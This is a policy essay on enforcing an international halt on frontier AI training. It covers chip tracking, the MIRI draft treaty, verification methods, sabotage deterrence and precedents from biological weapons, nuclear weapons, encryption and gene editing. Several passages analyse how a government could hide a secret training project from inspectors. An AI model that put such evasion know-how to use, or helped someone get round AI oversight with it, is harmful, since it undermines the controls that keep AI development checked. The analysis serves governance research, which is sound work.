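Another way around a ceiling is to spread one training run over many small sites. The chips in a normal run exchange results constantly, and the ordinary internet is too slow for that. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites merge their changes, so they exchange data much less often. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs, but were growing 20-fold a year while frontier runs grew fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years.

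Spreading a training run across many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. Forty-three sites with 750 H100s each could complete 10^26 operations in three months, but somebody would still have to get 32,000 chips past the officials tracking them. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, since most methods of spreading out a run require every site to hold the whole model. If that failed, governments could monitor smaller clusters, but they would then have to inspect many more ordinary businesses.

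According to Epoch AI, the open models that run on one gaming graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. These models don't get around a limit on training, because someone first trained them on a large cluster. But if a dangerous model's weights leaked, and developers shrank it as quickly as they have shrunk past models, governments would have about a year before people could run something equally good at home.

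The chips already sold are a bigger problem for the ceiling itself. Chip designers had shipped about 20 million by the end of 2025. A run of 10^26 operations would use about 1/400 of the world's compute at that time for three months. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch thinks smugglers had moved into China would be enough for 20 such runs at once, if somebody could gather them. Huawei's 2026 production is tiny compared with Nvidia's, but it would be enough for 27 runs.

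So even in a concentrated market, governments could control 95% of the world's chips and still miss enough to exceed a fixed ceiling many times over. Waiting for old chips to become useless wouldn't help much either. The last frontier model to use a leading chip typically comes out 3.9 years after the chip does, but developers drop old chips because new ones are cheaper to run. If a halt kept new chips off the market, developers would have good reason to keep the old ones working.

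### Whether better methods need big computers

The table of erosion rates assumes that methods keep improving during a halt. If researchers need huge clusters to find better methods, a limit on chips would also slow the improvements that undermine it.

Barnett's earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), suggests that many ideas take little compute to develop. He listed 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimated how much compute went into developing each. About half could have been developed even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips. The same was true of a limit on total operations equal to what OpenAI needed to train its 2019 model GPT-2. He concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute used to develop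 the most compute-intensive ideas was doubling every year.

Counting ideas gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a major advance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures how much each idea helped, and attributes 72% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. These gains grow with scale. In Ho's summary of the results, a Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. In the smallest runs, all the tested improvements together raised efficiency only about eightfold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also found that the most important advances tend to depend on large amounts of compute.

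Ho doesn't consider this conclusive. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the headline gain of about 20,000-fold comes from extending the trend to 10^23, 100,000 times larger. He adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which looks more like the result of better data than of old methods working better at larger scale.

Whether gains depend on scale makes a great difference to a halt. Normally economists and AI researchers multiply the two inputs, so that capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With that formula, better algorithms can replace compute indefinitely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, which amounts to

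C = T × min(A, T).

With compute fixed at 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but improving them further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. In that case, a limit on compute would eventually stop progress, even if AI systems were doing the research. But the paper also gives another reason why past methods work best at large scale. Compute was growing, so researchers looked for methods that would use it. If chips were scarce, they might look for methods that work well on small machines.

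The history of the Transformer supports both sides. In 2017, Google's researchers trained the largest of their first Transformers on eight chips in three and a half days, so a strict limit on compute would hardly have prevented the discovery. Most of the benefit came later, when companies trained far larger ones. Under a halt on large training runs, researchers would probably still have ideas but be unable to exploit the best of them. The ceiling would then lose its effect more slowly than Ho's tenfold rate implies, especially for very small clusters. Whoever trained the first large model after the halt would also have a stock of unused ideas to draw on.

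### What happens when a halt ends

This is one half of the overhang objection. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, gives the argument that methods and chips keep improving during a pause, so companies use all the accumulated improvements at once when the pause ends. The world then gets one big step to a model unlike any that anyone has tested, instead of many small steps that each give researchers a chance to find and fix problems.

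The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling the compute for research doubles the pace of progress. Under these assumptions, if governments stopped capability research for two years but let companies keep installing chips, compute would grow 16-fold. Research would then restart at roughly four times its old pace, not counting any ideas that had piled up during the pause.

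The size of the overhang depends on which halt governments choose. If they also stopped the growth of compute, there would be no new chips waiting. Even without such a rule, chip production might grow more slowly. *Pause For Thought* treats hardware progress as continuing regardless, which was reasonable when AI was a small customer. But in 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips bought over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging, according to Epoch AI. If companies could no longer train bigger models, they would order fewer chips, though they would still need some to serve customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Letting people keep using existing models would make a halt far easier to accept, but the revenue would also fund some of the chips that add to the overhang.

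Governments could also end a halt gradually. A ceiling that doubled every three months would take a year to rise 16-fold, and testers could study the models at each step. This works if all the countries that matter take part. In the 2023 debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that countries outside a pause would determine when it ended. As they caught up, the pausing countries would face pressure to lift the restrictions quickly, and would abandon the gradual return first.

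The other reply is that a jump could be worth the risk if researchers used the extra time to learn how to control AI. *Pause For Thought* points out that researchers learn more from advanced models, so some participants wanted to pause just before AI became dangerous. But nobody knows when that is, and waiting too long would rule out the easiest kind of halt, because once a model that can do AI research exists, governments have to control who runs it. The weights of the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive, and Barnett knows of no way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

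## Checking and enforcing a halt across borders

A country that stops training frontier models will want to know whether its rivals have stopped too, and will need a way to deal with countries that refuse. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at MIRI drafted a full treaty meant to do both in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want a halt that could last for decades, until researchers know how to control a superintelligence. They admit that, when they wrote the treaty, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign one.

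### The draft treaty

The United States and China would run the treaty through a council that decides by consensus and could later admit other countries. The limits on training depend on the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer submits its code and data, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
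| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model that existed before the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban would start at about a hundredth the scale of today's largest training runs, so nobody could legally train another model like the best existing ones. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a margin for error and for better methods.

The treaty would control chips because outsiders can't see how many operations a developer uses. Each country would have 120 days to find every group of AI chips on its territory more powerful than 16 H100s, register it, and move it to a declared building that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. The drafters calculate that 16 of them need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors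 would track new chips from the factory to a declared building, and factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The treaty would restrict the kinds of AI research that Barnett wants to limit, as well as work on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Officials would interview such staff, track where they work, and place auditors in the organisations most likely to break the ban.

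A country that suspected another of hiding a site could ask for a surprise inspection. If the council approved the request by consensus, the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The consensus rule would let the United States and China each block inspections of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries could still use spies and satellites.

A government could also break the treaty openly by taking over its own monitored data centres. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in 12 days, long before sanctions had any effect. If countries had destroyed their chips and chip factories instead of monitoring them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the drafters kept the chips so that people could go on using AI. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches that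 let each shut down the other's clusters, or move important clusters to third countries.

A country could leave the treaty legally with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking machines. A government that had decided to race to develop AI would be unlikely to do that willingly.

### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped and nobody restrained other countries, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. If the two countries signed a treaty, they would therefore have some time to deal with holdouts, but not decades.

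Treaty members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to holdouts. Few companies can make advanced chips, so a new haven would struggle to get them elsewhere. Holdouts could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would see what they were doing, unless members banned those rentals too. Taiwan, which most governments don't recognise as a state, could promise to follow the treaty without being recognised as a party, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

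*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a milder scheme that would regulate AI development without stopping it, and that answers the haven claim more directly. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify the countries that enforce them, rather than certifying individual companies. Each certified country would ban imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export chips to uncertified countries.

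Under this scheme, if a small country invited developers to train models without rules, those developers couldn't sell their models, or products that rely on them, in any certified country. They might also be unable to buy chips. Commercial developers would therefore have little reason to move there.

Countries would have to write the trade bans into their own laws to get certified. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes a special effort, which each government hopes another will make. With the bans already in law, punishment would be automatic, and a government that wanted to spare a friendly country would have to get the rules changed.

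Trager and colleagues borrowed the idea from aviation, shipping and finance. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. In 2022, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to measure whether money laundering fell. For AI, officials would also have to work out which models had contributed to a piece of software, which is harder than checking whether an airline has a licence.

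The scheme covers only civilian AI, so, like the EU's AI Act, it wouldn't restrain a hostile government's military projects. It also needs most large markets to take part. Trager and colleagues warn that if an important country left, others might drop their trade bans one after another. Losing foreign customers would hurt a small haven, but the United States or China could rely on its domestic market for a long time.

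### What inspectors could find

Inspectors would need to find existing chips, track new ones, and check how people use both. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for doing this. They concluded that finding hidden chips would be the first task to fail if people learned to train dangerous models on fewer chips.

Sales records are the obvious place to start looking for AI chips. Epoch AI's researchers used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments could demand manufacturers' full records, which would let them trace more. But a sales record doesn't show where a chip is now. Epoch's researchers, who looked only for large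 sites, located the buildings housing about 15% of the chips.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check whether buyers still have their chips. Officials would pick chips at random and tell the owner to return them at short notice. If a company had secretly passed on 5% of its chips, 60 random requests would have a 95% chance of catching it, since 0.95^60 is about 0.05. Export officials don't do this yet, but it requires no new technology. It works only on chips that someone has declared owning.

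Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power draw of 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Satellite images can also show the power lines that feed a large site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends combining the images with other evidence. Governments may share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. Smaller sites look like ordinary businesses, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than searching for data centres.

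Inspectors can enter a building and count the chips with today's technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as ready for use, but they take a lot of staff and don't show what happens between them. The most thorough audits, which would include destructive tests on sample chips, aren't feasible yet.

A count doesn't show whether a chip is running an old model or training a new one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical ways to find out:

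- **Security features in the chips** could record what the chips do. This would reveal the most, but each country would have to trust the other's chip designers, and owners might have to replace older chips.
- **Devices on the cables between chips** could compare the data passing through with what the owner declared. Inspectors could add some versions to existing data centres.
- **Power meters and similar sensors** could show how hard the chips are working. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared work and check that the total accounts for all the activity.

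All three need much more development before they could defeat a government determined to cheat. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure chip features would take two to five years, and had seen no significant progress since. Until those features are ready, they would keep inspectors on site permanently or switch the chips off. A cheaper measure is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would hinder training because the methods of 2025 need much faster connections for training than for running a finished model.

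Researchers disagree about how ready verification methods are. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that governments could check many agreements without speculative technology, some with existing hardware and others after major investment. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment is more cautious. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), he and Leicht describe the science of verification as nascent and say it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. The methods that work today are simple and mostly count and locate chips.

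Baker and colleagues also rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, which governments could use with little preparation. Nobody knows how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad.

A ban on research is the hardest part of a halt to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how someone could cheat by developing a forbidden method on a small secret cluster, then using it for a big training run on monitored chips. Inspectors who reviewed the code for that run might notice the new method, but they would have little chance of noticing the earlier experiments, which might need only a few chips.

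### A secret project

Suppose a government that has signed the treaty wants to secretly train a model with 10^26 operations in three months. It would need about 32,000 H100s, costing about $1 billion at 2025 prices. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 150 megawatts, so 32,000 would draw about 48 megawatts.

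China could easily find that many chips among those Epoch AI thinks smugglers have already brought in. For most other countries, buying the chips would be the hardest part to hide.

A single site would use nearly five times the power at which satellites can spot a data centre, so they could detect it unless the government put it underground or disguised it as a factory. To find disguised sites, Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, since smelters use similar amounts of electricity. The government could instead build ten sites with 3,200 chips, each using about 5 megawatts, which satellites might miss. But the sites would have to share the training over the internet, and the government would have to staff and guard ten buildings.

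Hiding the chips under the sea would be harder. Teague and colleagues found that inspectors would probably not detect the heat from a working underwater data centre, except in shallow, calm water. But it would be hard to build and repair. Only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables, and most carry transponders that reveal their position. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, the secret project would have about 1,400 interruptions in three months. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, for example by cleaning or replugging a connector, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed.

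On land, a secret project's own staff might report it. DeepSeek listed 199 authors on the paper for its V3 model, so a secret project might involve 500 people once it had hired builders, technicians and guards. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that somebody would do so would be 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%, within a year and 78% within three years. The one in 1,000 is a guess, and people whose families the government could punish might be much less likely to talk.

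Baker and colleagues expect several kinds of evidence to reinforce one another. If five independent methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. But one precaution can defeat several methods at once. A military base with its own power station would keep out inspectors, conceal the electricity use and make it easier for the government to watch the staff.

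The treaty forbids much smaller projects too, and these are harder to find. The table uses the drafters' views on how easily governments could find each cluster. It also uses their assumed speed of about 10^15 operations a second per chip, which is faster than the estimate of 32,000 chips assumes:

| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
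| 100,000 | 150 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 1.2 days | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.15 MW | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult |

A government could break the 10^24 limit in under two weeks with a cluster that inspectors might never find. It would gain little at first, because people can already download models trained with more operations than that. But if methods improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a run of 10^24 operations would match one of today's 10^26 runs in about four years. At Ho's tenfold rate, it would take two. A long halt therefore depends on the research ban, which inspectors can check less well than the other parts.

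Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post, applies an idea from cryptography that a cheater who has to stay hidden will hold back if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, is high enough. If cheating brings a gain G when it succeeds and a loss L when it is detected, a government will hold back when the chance of detection is above G ÷ (G + L). If the loss is three times the gain, any chance above 25% is enough. If success means permanent dominance, worth nine times the loss, the chance has to exceed 90%. Governments that think a superintelligence would escape its makers' control would see much less to gain, so the same inspections would deter them more easily.

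### Sabotage and force

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that fear of sabotage could restrain the great powers without a treaty. They argue that no superpower would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everybody, or keep control and dominate everybody else. Other states would disable the project first, and because every state would know this, none would make an all-out attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

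*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage might escalate, from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centres or chip factories. The Allies sabotaged Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, and the United States and Israel later used a computer virus to wreck Iranian centrifuges. The arrangement is stable only if each side is able to sabotage what the other is building and can see it, because the threat won't deter work that goes unnoticed.

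According to *Against racing to AGI*, sabotage could lead to escalation because the victim might treat it as an act of war. AI could also make data centres so secure that cyberattacks and other covert methods stopped working. Governments would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, which would be far more dangerous.

MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliating after an attack, and a nuclear attack is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a government has to strike before its rival builds superintelligence, without knowing how close the rival is or which project would succeed. It might attack an ordinary data centre by mistake, or wait too long. A strike would also only delay a rival that keeps its researchers and a copy of its model weights.

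A treaty could reduce these risks by defining what would provoke an attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that governments should shut down large AI training runs worldwide. He added that they should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre in a country outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war. Critics accused him of inciting violence. He replied that he was calling for governments to enforce a treaty, not for individuals to act on their own.

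The MIRI draft allows the same thing, with conditions. Except in emergencies, a country must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. It must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack. Gathering chips in declared buildings would make the chips easier to destroy, which the drafters consider an advantage.

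This threat would be most credible against a small country without nuclear weapons, where withholding chips would probably have worked anyway. If the violator were China or the United States, bombing its data centres could start a nuclear war. Force can therefore help the two countries police everybody else, but their own restraint would have to depend mainly on each believing that superintelligence is as dangerous to its builder as to its rivals.

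### Trust

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, argues that a pause needs trust that the great powers lack. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he writes that inspectors can't examine an AI model the way they examine nuclear centrifuges, because data, methods, chips and skilled people are spread across the world economy. He prefers rules that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force.

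He is right about models and methods, but the treaty would have inspectors count chips, which are much more like centrifuges. Governments could also prepare now by developing verification technology specifically for "mutually distrustful parties", as Fist and colleagues recommend. Distrust between countries is an obstacle to a treaty, but it is also much of the reason a treaty would need inspectors.

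Amir's objection is much stronger as a description of current politics. The Chinese and American governments don't want to slow down, and better sensors won't change that. Singer thinks China's position reflects its rivalry with America and could change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis led to cooperation between enemies fairly quickly. Either could happen, but a halt that depends on a frightening event might come too late.

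### Secrets

Inspectors could learn how a rival's best models work, and hackers could steal whatever the inspectors had collected. The MIRI draft limits these risks by supervising inspectors when they look at code and data, and by forbidding them to take storage devices away. But it also requires the treaty's staff to report everything they learn to both the American and Chinese governments. A Chinese official could get details of American training methods that distillation would never reveal. Those methods would be worth less during a halt, because nobody could legally use them on a large scale, but they would become valuable again as soon as the halt ended or someone broke it.

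Baker and colleagues would rather have secure machines check the data and report only whether the developer complied. No such machines exist yet that both sides would trust. Trager and colleagues would have each country's regulator inspect its own companies, so the international body would see much less. This protects secrets better, but it relies on each regulator's honesty, so it is better at catching companies that might cheat their government than governments that might cheat each other.

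### Power

The treaty would let officials track chips and researchers, decide which ideas people may work on, and perhaps switch off data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers, but argue that a race would concentrate power much more, because an obedient superintelligence might put between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. To limit misuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

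Although the treaty would have several members, the United States and China would control it at first. They could veto any change to the rules, while other members could only make suggestions. If either bombed a data centre without good reason, it could presumably block the council from ruling against it. The comparison with a race is persuasive if superintelligence is only a few years away. If it is decades away, or if several competing developers would build it, the treaty would create broad policing powers to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

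Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only operations that use thousands of chips for months, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would exempt universities and small companies, but it would also miss a cluster of 1,000 chips, which can exceed MIRI's limit in 12 days. A less intrusive treaty would therefore need a higher limit on training, which would increase the risk that somebody trains a dangerous model below it.

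## What happened when other technologies were restricted

Nobody has yet enforced an international halt on AI, but governments and scientists have restricted other technologies that people had strong reasons to want. If restraint only changes who builds a technology first, somebody else should have built each of these soon afterwards, and if strict rules create havens, the work should have moved to countries without them.

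### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The convention had no formal system for monitoring compliance, as The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* points out.

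The Soviet Union broke the treaty from the start. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructs why, partly from interviews with former weapons scientists. The programme began in 1928, and by the late 1960s it was so unproductive that the military considered closing it, according to one of its scientists. Soviet biology was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

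Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories, which were becoming cancer research centres, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that America was still making biological weapons. American spies had encouraged this belief in the late 1960s by spreading false hints of a secret programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that two historians called this deception "a horrendous mistake".

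Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew that America had stopped its biological weapons program, but wouldn't necessarily have told the officials who made the decisions. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to get money for weapons. Inspectors could likewise certify that a country had stopped training AI models and still fail to convince a rival whose own agencies wanted a race.

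Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that it spread to more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American analysts doubted this but had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

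The Soviet programme's record suggests that whistleblowers might not expose a secret AI project. If 5,000 people knew what the programme was for, its one defector in 17 years amounts to one per 85,000 person-years. If people on a secret AI project were equally reluctant, a staff of 500 would have less than a 2% chance of producing a defector within three years. The chance may be higher today, because the Soviet Union guarded its borders unusually closely and an engineer can now send a file abroad without leaving home.

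The Soviet government gained little from cheating on the biological weapons ban. It couldn't use the weapons to deter anyone, because it had to deny having them, and its plan to put germs on its largest missiles never reached testing. The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons because it still had nuclear weapons. A secret AI model would be much more useful, since a government could use it for hacking or research without revealing that the model existed.

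The US State Department still believes that North Korea has an offensive biological weapons programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in August 2026, more than half a century after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, its members were still negotiating over how to verify compliance.

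### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there could be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep theirs. All other members promise not to build any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their reactors and uranium. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict. South Africa secretly built six bombs and then dismantled them.

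The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed and that a similar treaty wouldn't restrain AI either. It says five countries had nuclear weapons when the treaty began and four more have acquired them since, and that the treaty didn't deter Pakistan or North Korea. It also says most American allies gave up the idea of a bomb because they trusted the United States to defend them, and that South Korea and Japan are reconsidering because they trust it less.

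The count makes the treaty look less effective than it was. Israel, one of the four, probably had its first bombs before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. North Korea is the only country that joined and went on to build a bomb. But the Free Beacon is right that American power mattered, and it often worked together with the treaty. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, defected with evidence of secret weapons work, and Washington made Taiwan shut it down. Washington had grounds for the demand because Taiwan had signed the treaty, and Taiwan couldn't refuse because it depended on American protection.

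The Free Beacon adds that Washington has no comparable guarantee to offer for AI. That is true of China, which wouldn't accept American protection, but smaller countries might accept access to American chips and models instead. Washington could take that access away if they cheated.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the treaty restrained the countries that didn't have the bomb much more than those that did. The American and Soviet arsenals kept growing until the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. It has about 12,200 today. The nuclear record is therefore much better evidence that the United States and China could restrain everybody else than that they would restrain themselves.

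The nuclear trade also produced a haven that served hostile governments. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them for Pakistan's bomb. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His main middleman, Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, worked from a computer company in Dubai, where officials hardly checked what passed through the port. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made centrifuge parts and said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry.

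In October 2003 American and allied officials diverted a ship bound for Libya to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts made by Scomi on board. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. His network had operated for about 16 years, but its customers still had to build and run enormous plants to enrich uranium. Libya never got close to a bomb, Iran isn't one of the nine nuclear-armed states, and North Korea made its first bombs with plutonium from its own reactor.

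The UN Security Council then required every country to control exports of this kind. The United Arab Emirates passed such a law in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010, so closing the gaps took years even after they were well known. Malaysia is now one of the main places where Chinese AI developers rent American chips.

### Cloned and edited children

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since. A European treaty forbids human cloning in the countries that have ratified it, but no worldwide treaty does, and the United States has no federal law against it, so anyone who wanted to try had plenty of places to go. A religious sect claimed in December 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never provided evidence.

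People had little to gain from cloning humans and much to lose. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a doctor with that success rate in humans would be ruined. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the method can probably work in humans too.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) considers human genetic modification a better example because it could make a country more competitive. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided it without an explicit agreement. But a government that edited embryos today would wait at least twenty years for the benefits, while a company that trains a better AI model can start selling it within months.

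In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced in China that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. China's guidelines already forbade such work but set no criminal penalty, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

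John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, avoided US rules by carrying out part of a treatment in Mexico. He helped a woman who carried a fatal genetic disease by moving the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg, which had healthy mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy). Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering such procedures. His team made the embryo in the United States and implanted it in Mexico, where, he told *New Scientist*, "there are no rules". The baby was born in 2016, and the next year the FDA told him to stop advertising the treatment. Britain had legalised a similar procedure in 2015, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births.

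Several American companies now want to edit embryos. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up whose backers include Sam Altman, had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it would go ahead only if its research showed that editing was safe. Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, has considered working in Honduras. Few countries have written laws for something nobody there has tried, so a small clinic can look for a country without them.

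### Encryption

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies generally needed a licence to export software that used keys longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The government wanted to keep reading foreigners' messages, but companies wanted to sell secure software everywhere.

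Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and 40-bit encryption to everyone else. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message that used the weaker version in eight days with about 120 computers.

Officials had no practical way to stop people from copying code. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread around the world. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad.

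Some encryption work moved to other countries when the United States restricted encryption exports. The American company RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 to develop products that it couldn't export from the United States. Volunteers wrote the encryption for the OpenBSD operating system outside the United States and distributed it from Canada. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999. The US government lifted most of the controls in January 2000.

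Of these cases, this one best supports both objections to strict rules. The controls delayed strong encryption for ordinary foreign customers by several years, but hardly inconvenienced criminals or governments that were willing to download it. They also harmed Americans, because programmers left the old weak settings in browsers and servers, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could force modern connections to use them.

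### Recombinant DNA

By 1974 biologists could move genes from one organism to another. That July, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or genes from tumour viruses.

No law supported the request to pause, and nobody inspected laboratories. But few people could do the experiments, most of them knew one another, and they depended on the same journals and funders. Berg later wrote that everyone had observed the pause. It ended after about seven months, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on precautions that matched the danger of each experiment.

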